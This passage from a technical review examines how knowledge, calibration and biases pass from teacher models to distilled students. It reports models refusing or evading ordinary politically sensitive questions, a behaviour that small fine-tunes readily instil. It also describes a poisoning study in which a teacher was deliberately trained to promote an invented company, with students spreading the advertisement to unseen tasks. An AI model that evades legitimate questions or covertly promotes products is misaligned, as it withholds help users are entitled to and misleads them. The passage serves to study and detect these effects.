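In another part of the study, closer to black-box distillation, the team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 15,000 Alpaca examples, whose answers came from the closed text-davinci-003. A judging model's preference for its answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Its accuracy on held-out facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from the peak, ending 2.6 points below where it started. This resembles the 2023 result, in which people liked the answers more but factual accuracy did not improve. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's own earlier outputs cut the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7.

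The distribution of unknown facts matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They mostly used the same small Qwen model, with no teacher. When every training example of one attribute was new to the model, accuracy on familiar people for that attribute fell by more than half. Even a few new examples did serious damage if the training set contained no familiar ones of the same kind. The affected models showed weaker attention to the person's name in the question, and a few familiar facts late in training largely repaired this. A whole topic that the student doesn't know is therefore a bigger concern for a builder than the same number of unknown facts scattered among familiar ones.

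### Distilled reasoning models on factual questions

Mathematics scores don't reveal this kind of loss. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, gave distilled reasoning models and their starting models two tests of factual knowledge. TriviaQA has general trivia questions, and SimpleQA has harder ones that its makers chose because GPT-4 got them wrong. The first four students in the table learned from the open DeepSeek-R1, and the last is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, distilled from larger open models in its own family. Scores are percentages before and after distillation:

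| Starting model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | 34.7 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | 36.9 → 35.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 35.2 → 25.6 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | 48.0 → 46.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | 34.2 → 33.8 |

All five averages fell, but only the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA's fell by a lot. On TriviaQA, this student got 52.8% of the questions wrong and its teacher got 21.0% wrong, so on at least 31.8% of the questions the student was wrong and the teacher was right.

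Long reasoning doesn't always reduce factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 itself beat DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, by 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 on TriviaQA. R1's developers had fine-tuned it on reasoning text and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The other three models trained in both stages also improved. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

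The team used another language model to check the wrong answers for two faults. One was flaw repetition, which means going over the same mistaken line of thought in different words, sometimes until the model runs out of space. The judge model flagged it in 9.7% of a DeepSeek student's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 5.6% and 5.8% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, a model with both training stages. The paper is inconsistent about whether the student had 7 billion or 32 billion weights, so size could explain some of the difference.

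The other fault is an answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled student settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band. Such mismatches made up only 1.0% of the student's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 1.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 1.0% on both for GLM-4-Z1-32B, so they explain little of the loss.

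To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of answers that agreed with the majority as the model's confidence. After distillation, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.112 to 0.127, and rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. They also argue that distilled models lose information about their own uncertainty from their hidden states, but nearly all the scores reported for this test are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so this claim needs checking.

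The size of the change to the weights doesn't explain the losses. GLM-4-Z1-32B had moved much further from its starting weights than the distilled models, yet it improved. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that penalising changes to the weights did little to prevent forgetting. But Yao's team tested released models, which differ in their training data and length of training as well as in method. Their scores are evidence that these distilled models have somewhat less knowledge than their starting models, but can't be used to identify which part of the training was responsible.

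### Text that is improbable to the student

A correct answer can also be hard to learn from because of how the teacher writes. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, define a perplexity premium, which compares the teacher's text with the student's own at the same point in a task:

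premium = average of −log p_S over the teacher's tokens − average of −log p_S over the student's tokens

If the student typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's tokens 0.2, the perplexities are 1.25 and 5, and the premium is log 5 − log 1.25 ≈ 1.39.

One study examined web agents, which are models that operate a browser. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, a plan and some notes, then takes one action, such as a click. The teacher was GPT-5.5, a closed model. Its reasoning had up to ten times the perplexity of the student's own, while its actions were much less surprising. The action that fixed a mistake accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trained the student to copy the teacher's wording.

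The main student was an open Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion weights. After imitating GPT-5.5's successful runs, it completed 29.8% of the test tasks, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 then went through 15 training tasks that the student had failed, found the first mistake in each and rewrote the steps from there. Students trained on these corrections completed 33.0% of the test tasks when GPT-5.5 wrote in its own style, and 41.1% when its prompt included three samples of the student's writing and an instruction to change only the wording.

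The 8.1-point difference is about two standard errors. The standard errors were calculated as if three runs of the same 103 tasks were 309 independent trials, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Low perplexity alone doesn't make corrections effective training data. When the student rewrote GPT-5.5's corrections in its own style, the success rate was only 25.9%, perhaps because some of the useful reasoning was lost. Giving less weight to improbable tokens scored 33.0%, against 36.3% with equal weights, and the two methods did equally well when Ishmam and Marino also penalised drift from the student's earlier reasoning. Evidently, the student needs to learn from some of the tokens it finds improbable. They got their best result by giving more weight to the sentences that most raised the student's probability of taking the right action. A student with 9 billion parameters stayed at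 24–26% when it was simply trained for longer on the original runs.

A closed teacher may lose some of its advantage if its style is less familiar to the student. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small Qwen students learned more from summaries by the open Qwen3-14B than from those by the closed GPT-5-mini or by human experts. The lower the students' perplexity on a source's summaries before training, the more they learned from that source. This is weak evidence that perplexity was the cause, because there were only three sources and the best teacher came from the students' own model family.

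*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that differences in style also make the student more likely to drift into contexts its training didn't cover when solutions are long. A student with a 99% chance of staying in familiar contexts at each step has only a 13% chance of staying in them for 200 steps. The paper proposes having the teacher write several correct solutions and selecting among them using the student's probabilities.

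*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking this more directly, by showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. A builder can do this before training and without access to the teacher's weights, as long as the teacher's service shows its reasoning and there is an answer key.

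## How confidence and calibration change in distillation

A student model can learn good answers from its teacher and still have confidence that doesn't match how often it is right. A model's confidence shows in its token probabilities, in stated figures such as "80% sure", and in how firmly it words an answer. Training on a teacher's text affects these differently, so the same student can word an answer tentatively while giving it a probability near 1.

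### What the text carries

The student learns about the teacher's token probabilities only from how often each answer occurs in the teacher's text. A single answer to a question reveals very little about those probabilities, which is another reason to store several answers per prompt, as Cui and Pei did. The student can also learn how often the teacher gives each answer from many similar questions with one answer each, as long as it can't distinguish the questions that got the less likely answer.

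A student model learns its teacher's written confidence levels as it learns any other text. Suppose a teacher writes "80% sure" on a certain kind of question and is right 80% of the time. If a smaller student copies the number but gets only half of these questions right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The number reflects the teacher's accuracy, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss compares it with the student's own.

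A student model picks up its teacher's wording as a style. The students that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's text copied its authoritative tone almost completely but remained much less accurate on facts. Students can copy hedges in the same way. Training treats "probably" like any other token, so a student can learn to write it wherever the teacher tended to, whether or not its own answer is in doubt.

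### Overconfidence from a calibrated teacher

The way a builder collects answers can make a student overconfident even if the teacher's probabilities are exactly right. For example, a teacher might answer a large set of questions with two possible answers each, giving its preferred answer, A, a probability of 0.7 every time. Because the teacher is calibrated, A is right on 70% of the questions and the other answer, B, is right on 30%. The builder collects one answer per question, and the student can't tell on which questions B is right.

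At temperature 1, A makes up 70% of the training data. The student learns to give A a probability of 0.7, which is correct. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so A's share rises to 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%, as in the earlier calculation. At temperature 0, the teacher always answers A. A student that copies the data then has these properties:

| Sampling temperature | Student's confidence in A | How often A is right | Student's ECE | Training answers that are right |
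|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 70% | 0.145 | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 70% |

A builder might still lower the temperature because, as the last column shows, doing so makes more of the training answers right. An accuracy test would not detect the harm to calibration, because under greedy decoding all three students answer A every time and score 70%.

In the earlier example of random errors, the teacher's more probable answer was always right, so making it more common only helped. Here it is wrong on 30% of questions. As before, a majority vote over five samples has almost the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. For long answers, temperature acts on every token, so the formula no longer gives the share of each final answer. Temperature 0 still removes all the variation between samples.

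Keeping only correct answers has a similar effect. If the teacher samples at temperature 1 and we delete every wrong answer, the correct A answers that remain cover 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions, and the correct B answers cover 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A therefore makes up 0.49/0.58 = 84.5% of the remaining answers, the same share as at temperature 0.5. The shares match because a calibrated teacher that gives an answer with probability p is also right with probability p, so the answer's weight after filtering is p². The student is still overconfident by 14.5 points, even though every remaining answer is correct.

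This happens because the filter removes more data from the questions where A is wrong. If the builder keeps asking the teacher each question until it gives one right answer, A's share returns to 70%. With a limit of four attempts per question, A's share would be about 75%, because the teacher fails all four attempts on 24% of the questions where B is right but on under 1% of those where A is right.

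Filtering can also distort written confidence. Suppose that a teacher writes "90% sure" on half of the questions and "50% sure" on the other half, and is right exactly that often. After filtering removes the wrong answers, only 36% of the remaining examples contain "50% sure". A student that can't tell the two groups of questions apart will write "90% sure" too often. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the related argument in *The Illusion of Certainty* that a student trained only on successful attempts learns their confident tone and then uses it on questions that it gets wrong.

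### How well calibrated closed models are

A closed teacher may also be miscalibrated to begin with. In the best-known early case, GPT-4's calibration got worse during the training that turned it into an assistant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that training on human preferences can reduce calibration. Customers get the model after this training, so a student learns from the less calibrated version.

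More recent closed models differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, asked several of them to answer chemistry questions and state their confidence:

| Closed model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 |
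| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 98.4% | 0.365 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 |

The paper's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 don't fit its description of overconfidence as pervasive even among the most advanced models. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident on average, by 2.5 points. Its ECE of 0.106 is much larger than that, so it must have been overconfident on some groups of answers and underconfident on others. These results cover one subject and one way of asking, and all three companies have since released newer models.

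The choice of teacher should matter for a student that copies written confidence, though this is an inference, since the test involved no distillation from these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, so a student could learn little from it beyond writing "100%". Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was much more informative, but it described Claude's own chances of being right. A student that copied Claude's average confidence of 84% and got half of the questions right would be overconfident by 34 percentage points.

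### Passing on an overconfident teacher's probabilities

Two studies show what happens when a student learns directly from the probabilities of an overconfident open teacher. They provide little evidence of how much of the effect would remain if the student learned from the teacher's text instead.

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer choices. The teacher was the open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was a classifier with 86 million parameters that chose among the five answers. The training loss gave a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's probabilities and 0.3 to matching the true answers.

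The teacher's average confidence was 74.5% and its accuracy was 44.7%, a gap of about 30 points. The student's average confidence was 48% and its accuracy was 26.6%, a gap of about 21 points. Brown and Russell describe this as the teacher's miscalibration passing to the student. That is fair, since the student was also overconfident, but it was much less confident than the teacher. It was also much less accurate, scoring only 6.6 points above the 20% expected from guessing.

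A second student gives better evidence that the teacher's probabilities were responsible. The researchers first trained a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's hidden states and predicts the right answer. The probe was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. They then trained the same kind of student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's. This student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so the gap fell to 6 points, and accuracy improved slightly. Nobody outside the company can use a probe on a closed model, because it requires access to the model's hidden states.

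Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, changed the teacher's confidence without changing its answers. They worked with image classifiers, which sorted pictures into 100 classes. Before distillation, they applied a temperature of 1.5 to the teacher's probabilities, which spreads them out but leaves the most probable class the same. The table shows the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident groups, in percentage points, before and after this change:

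| Teacher and student | Teacher's overconfidence | Student's overconfidence | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 → 1.2 | 16.9 → 8.5 | 72.7% → 73.7% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 11.2 → 2.4 | 11.1 → 2.9 | 75.3% → 75.9% |

Because only the teacher's confidence changed, this is fairly direct evidence that a student inherits overconfidence from the probabilities it learns from. Some of the student's overconfidence appears to have other causes, since ShuffleNetV1 was still overconfident by 8.5 points after its teacher's overconfidence had almost gone. One likely cause is the true labels, which made up a tenth of the training loss and always give one class a probability of 100%. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why a slightly underconfident teacher can produce a better student.

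They also explain why accuracy improves. An overconfident teacher puts nearly all of its probability on one class, so its output is hardly more informative than a plain label, and the student loses the information about which classes resemble each other. Across 17 teachers, the teacher's calibration error explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy for two students, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% for one and 56% for the other.

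With a closed teacher that returns only text, the nearest equivalent would be to sample at a temperature above 1, if the service allows it. This would flatten the distribution of short answers but would probably also add mistakes to long ones.

### Teachers that see more than the student

A teacher's confidence can also be justified by information that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* studies this in self-distillation, where one open model serves as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes extra material, such as a worked solution or feedback on earlier attempts. The student writes an answer followed by a confidence number, and training lowers the reverse KL between the student's token probabilities and the teacher's, including the probabilities for the confidence number.

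Write μ(x) for the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) for the teacher's chance when it also sees the material z. The student should state μ(x), but it learns from a teacher whose confidence reflects μ_T(x, z). If the extra material helps on average, then:

average of [μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

A model might solve a problem 30% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when it can see the solution. A student that solves the problem 30% of the time but learns to write "95% sure" is overconfident by 65 points. If extra material such as a solution helps the teacher, training on the teacher's stated confidence pushes the student toward overconfidence, but this argument doesn't show by how much.

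The experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. In one method, called SDFT, the teacher saw expert demonstrations. In the other, SDPO, it saw the model's own successful attempts. Each cell gives average stated confidence, then accuracy:

| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
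|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7%, 31.0% | 97.2%, 49.1% | 93.5%, 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1%, 64.7% | 99.6%, 67.6% | 97.3%, 66.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1%, 33.8% | 88.2%, 45.2% | 94.9%, 63.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1%, 54.4% | 98.1%, 67.6% | 98.5%, 68.0% |

By their own measure, Zhang and colleagues' students became less overconfident after distillation in all eight comparisons, although the paper concludes that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The measure is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Both rose in every comparison, but accuracy rose by more. The gap shrank by only 0.4 points for Qwen3-8B on tools after SDFT, and by nearly 46 points for the same model on chemistry after SDPO.

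The paper's stronger evidence of harm comes from Qwen3-8B's tool-use results. After SDFT, the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. The chance that a right answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, so the model's confidence became nearly useless for finding mistakes. Among the other three combinations of model and task, the same measure rose in two and fell in one.

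When the team trained a model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, the model was also more overconfident than before training in all four cases. The increase was under one point in three of them and about 8 points for Olmo trained on tools and tested on chemistry. A builder who checks calibration only on questions like those in the training set could miss this increase.

Another experiment supports the explanation that the student was copying an unsuitable target. The team replaced the confidence number in the training examples with the student's own success rate and changed nothing else in the SDFT method. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on chemistry was 38.2% instead of 97.2%, with about the same accuracy (50.0%). Stated confidence can therefore change almost independently of skill, which makes it possible to recalibrate a student afterwards.

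The same mismatch could easily arise with a closed teacher. A builder may put reference documents or the correct answer in the teacher's prompt to get better training text, then leave them out of the student's. The student would then learn to write as confidently as if it had seen that material. Even without extra material in the prompt, a larger teacher's confidence rests partly on facts that the student hasn't learned. Both points are inferences from the open-model experiments, which used reverse KL and the teacher's token probabilities, so the size of the effect may differ when a student learns only from text.

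### Decisive and hesitant wording

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues at Yale (2026) compared the wording of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, with that of a distilled student, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. They also computed a token-based score, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

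On both tests, the student was more decisive than DeepSeek-R1 and had a higher token-based score, although DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the student's decisiveness was 0.74 and its accuracy was 40%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its decisiveness was 0.68 and its accuracy was 6%. So this student did not pick up its teacher's more cautious manner, even though the text it learned from contained that caution.

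The paper says the student learned from R1-0528, a revised version of DeepSeek-R1, but it refers to the large model in the comparison only as DeepSeek-R1. If that was the original version, part of the difference could come from the revision instead of the distillation.

In the same study, versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on two million reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 wrote more hesitantly than the original models. On SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen and from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama. The token-based score fell much less for Qwen, from 0.91 to 0.82, and rose for Llama, from 0.74 to 0.79. A score based partly on hidden states rose slightly for both. The fine-tuned models' text contained more self-questioning and self-correction, but their internal confidence stayed high.

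These results can both be true, because one compares a student with its teacher and the other compares students with the same models before distillation. A model can learn many of its teacher's hedges and still hedge less than it did before. The wording did not become a reliable guide to whether the answer was right in either case.

Gani and colleagues mainly measured faithfulness, which is how well the wording matches the model's internal confidence. For a reasoning step with decisiveness D and internal confidence C, it is:

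faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

The student had a higher weighted average of this score than DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam (0.785 against 0.736) and about the same on SuperGPQA (0.766 against 0.769). But a model whose expressed and internal confidence are both high counts as perfectly faithful even when its answer is wrong, so a good score doesn't mean good calibration. The result also depends on how one measures internal confidence. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based score but at only 0.10 with a measure based on repeated sampling.

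This is a reason not to judge a student by the tone of its closed teacher. A cautious closed model could well produce a decisive student, but the Yale study doesn't test such a teacher.

### Reasoning can improve stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. It compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same four base models. The models answered questions from six question sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure.

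One of the six was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a student fine-tuned on text from the open DeepSeek-R1. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although their accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 71.8%). On a second set of factual questions, the student again had a lower ECE (0.195 against 0.297), despite being slightly less accurate (49.1% against 51.7%). Better answers therefore can't explain its lower ECE. The Qwen model chose one of the two highest confidence levels more than 80% of the time, while the student used a wider range but rarely reported confidence below 55%.

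Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' behaviours while reasoning, such as considering another answer or checking a fact. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, and worsened when the team removed these behaviours from the text. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when their prompts included examples of this kind of reasoning.

The exact count of 33 needs checking because the paper's main results list identical scores on every measure for QwQ (one of the reasoning models) and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. One set is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

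The result is consistent with the earlier examples. A student that copies "80% sure" learns a number that reflects the teacher's confidence, but if it learns to check its answers, it can base the number on what it finds, including its own failure to confirm a fact. This would explain how text from a teacher can improve the student's calibration, although the study didn't test whether R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was as well calibrated as DeepSeek-R1.

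Results also depend on how a model is asked for its confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two of the other reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence unprompted, so the team had to make them do so before they chose a confidence level. In normal use, they may never take this step. Yao and colleagues, who measured confidence by agreement between samples, found that ECE rose slightly after distillation in one student of DeepSeek-R1. A student can improve on one measure of calibration and get worse on another.

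Students of closed models may get less of this benefit, because some services hide the teacher's reasoning and return only its conclusions. The student is then trained on the teacher's final confidence but not on the checks that led to it. Whether this cancels the improvement is an open question.

### The calibration-transfer gap in agents

An agent may take many steps to complete a task, such as searching the web, opening pages and filling in forms. Partway through, its user may want to know how likely it is to succeed. Lin and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a builder develops a confidence estimate on a teacher agent and then uses it with a student.

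Call everything that the agent has done and seen so far its history. The estimate gives each history a score c, the predicted chance that the whole task will succeed. Suppose that it is calibrated for the teacher, so that the teacher completes 80% of the tasks when the score is 0.8. The calibration-transfer gap is the largest error that the same estimate makes on the student's histories:

gap = largest value, over all scores c, of |student's success rate when the score is c − c|

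If the student completes only half of the tasks when the score is 0.8, the gap is at least 0.3. A gap is likely because a less capable student may fail from a position where the teacher would have succeeded. Small differences between the two also add up over a long task, so the student reaches situations that the teacher rarely met and for which the estimate was never calibrated.

On-policy distillation might reduce the second problem, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. The survey of 120 core papers found none that tested the calibration of whole-task success on a student's own histories. The closest work passed on calibrated beliefs about single turns. The gap is therefore well defined and there are good reasons to expect it, but its typical size is unknown for both open and closed teachers. Because the gap is defined by the worst score, it could also be large because of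 a score that the estimate rarely gives.

Calibrated confidence at each step would not be enough either. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds 81% of the time. If both steps always fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if they never fail together, 80%. Confidence at each step is the same in all three cases, and the success rates can differ much more over dozens of steps.

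In one of the survey's own tests, which involved no distillation, agents answered a chain of questions, and the team multiplied together the agents' stated confidence at each step. The product was far above the real success rate, mainly because the agents were overconfident at individual steps. This overconfidence raised the product by about 0.47, and the tendency of failures to occur together offset only about 0.05 of that.

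In other tests, which followed agents for up to 50 steps, averaging over a whole run could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. A builder who distils an agent should therefore run the student on complete tasks and compare its confidence with the outcome separately for early and late steps. This requires only a record of the student's runs and results, so it works just as well when the teacher is closed.

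## How social, commercial and hidden biases pass to the student

A bias is a systematic error, so taking more samples from the teacher doesn't remove it. A builder often can't filter it out with an answer key either, because no key gives the right shop to recommend or the right way to write about immigration. The student learns the biases that are visible in the teacher's text, and it can also pick up others that the text never mentions.

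### Social bias after neutral prompts

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had two open teachers, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, answer the Alpaca prompts, which are ordinary requests with no focus on social groups. They trained three students, LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, on each set of answers. One of their tests was BBQ, a set of questions that shows whether a model relies on stereotypes.

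After LLaMa2-13B trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers, its bias score for disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%, although its other scores on this test tended to fall. Some students became less biased even though their teacher's bias score was higher than theirs. A teacher's score is therefore a poor predictor of its student's, at least when the prompts have little to do with the bias.

Toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive text, rose by at least 8% in five of the six combinations. In two of the six, the model had trained on its own answers, so toxicity rose in at least one model that couldn't have inherited the increase from another teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on everyday tasks makes a model forget some of its safety training. To separate such side effects from inheritance, an experimenter needs a control student that has the same starting weights and training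 budget but learns from a different source of answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, directly controlled the bias in the training text. They prompted the open Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write text with six kinds of gender or cultural bias. The text conveyed bias either through context or by comparing groups, and in each case the bias concerned one trait, combined several, or was implicit, for example in a person's name. They then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of this text and real data, containing zero to 50% generated text, and tested it on ten tasks.

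Adding the biased text made the model better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, regardless of the kind of bias or the share of generated text in the data. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but more for men. On tasks closely tied to bias, such as detecting misogyny, performance generally fell as the share grew. On less closely related tasks, it often improved when the share was 10% or 20%, so a developer who checks only general scores could conclude that the generated text was helping.

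In the hiring test, the largest disparities came from text the model wrote when the prompt gave no gender cues and the data was not balanced between men and women. Most builders collect data in roughly this way. When the team repeated the cycle of generating text and training on it, the gaps between groups grew, and eventually performance fell for the majority groups too.

The team tried three remedies: putting a marker in front of text that might be biased, masking words that refer to groups, and adding a loss term that pulls the generated text towards the distribution of real text. Each helped with some tasks and biases, but none helped with all of them. In the main experiments, the model learned from its own text instead of a separate teacher's. These experiments are good evidence of what biased training text does, but they don't show how much bias an ordinary teacher would put into it.

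### When the student is more biased than its teacher

A student can also show a bias more often than the teacher it learned from. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, used an open teacher, Gemma2-9B, that they had deliberately given a habit of promoting an invented company called Gibble. The student was the smaller Gemma2-2B, which learned from the teacher's text on ten tasks. The table shows how often each model promoted the company, averaged over three runs:

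| Model | Tasks in the student's training data | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biased teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Its student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

A student of an unbiased teacher never promoted the company Gibble. On the ten training tasks, the biased teacher and its student promoted it at rates that differed by about as much as repeated runs did, so the student had copied the teacher's rate, as the forward-KL identity predicts. On unseen tasks, the biased teacher's student promoted Gibble about six times as often as its teacher did.

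A likely reason is that about 69% of the student's training answers, across ten different tasks, contained the advertisement. Little in this data indicated that the advertisement belonged with only some requests. In a second experiment, the teacher promoted the company only when summarising product reviews. Its student promoted it in 76.9% of these summaries, compared with 69.4% for the teacher, and never on other tasks.

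Across all their models, Chaudhari and colleagues found that students showed the bias on unseen tasks about 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers. The highest ratios call for some caution because a very low rate in the teacher inflates them. For example, one Qwen teacher promoted Gibble on just 1.6% of unseen tasks. Students also showed other biases more often than their teachers, such as recommending added meat when summarizing recipes.

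The biased models did as well as unbiased ones on a general knowledge test, so that kind of test would not have revealed the bias. Checking the teacher on a random mix of requests would not have revealed much either, if few of the requests resembled the student's training tasks. To find such a bias, a builder has to test the student itself, including on tasks missing from its training data.

### Political bias and the choice of prompts

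A teacher's bias can almost vanish in distillation if the builder's prompts never bring it out. The open model DeepSeek-R1 evades many questions that are politically sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (2025) describes 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with a stock reply, although three models from American companies raised no safety objection to them. R1's six distilled students, built on Qwen and Llama models, evaded only 0.15% to 0.30% of these prompts. Their training samples mainly taught reasoning, and probably few touched on Chinese politics.

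In a follow-up experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus only 30 of R1's evasive answers about Taiwan. The student then evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also became more evasive on other sensitive subjects.

Other researchers have found more censorship in R1's students. According to *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), distilled Qwen students refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the full R1, which returned an error or an empty reply on only 12 of 646 topics, and cites a study that found a much higher censorship rate in the Qwen students. These studies used different prompts and counted different things as censorship. The *R1dacted* collection contains only prompts that R1 evaded,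 so R1's rate on them is necessarily 100%. Some of the students' refusals may come from their Qwen starting models, which are also Chinese.

The best evidence on closed teachers comes from *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights on two datasets. WildChat, as they describe it, contains conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains answers from text-davinci-003. They then asked each student 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

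The students took on the stance of their training text, often very early in training. Among the samples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

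Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on human preferences rarely changes these stances. Most of the shifts they report are smaller, but one method moved a student 27 points towards support on climate change. The comparison between WildChat and Alpaca also can't isolate the teacher's contribution, because people wrote WildChat's prompts and a model wrote most of Alpaca's. A cleaner test would have two closed teachers answer the same prompts.

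What GPT-3.5 wrote for a training dataset mattered more to the student's political leanings than how GPT-3.5 itself answers a questionnaire. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports GPT-3.5's results on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with two axes, economic and social, that each run from −10 to 10. The model's economic score was −6.59 and its social score was −6.07. Both are well into the left-libertarian quadrant, yet training on GPT-3.5's conversations made students more neutral. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes an OpenAI model fine-tuned on conservative magazines and books, together with right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. That model moved to the right on all four tests.

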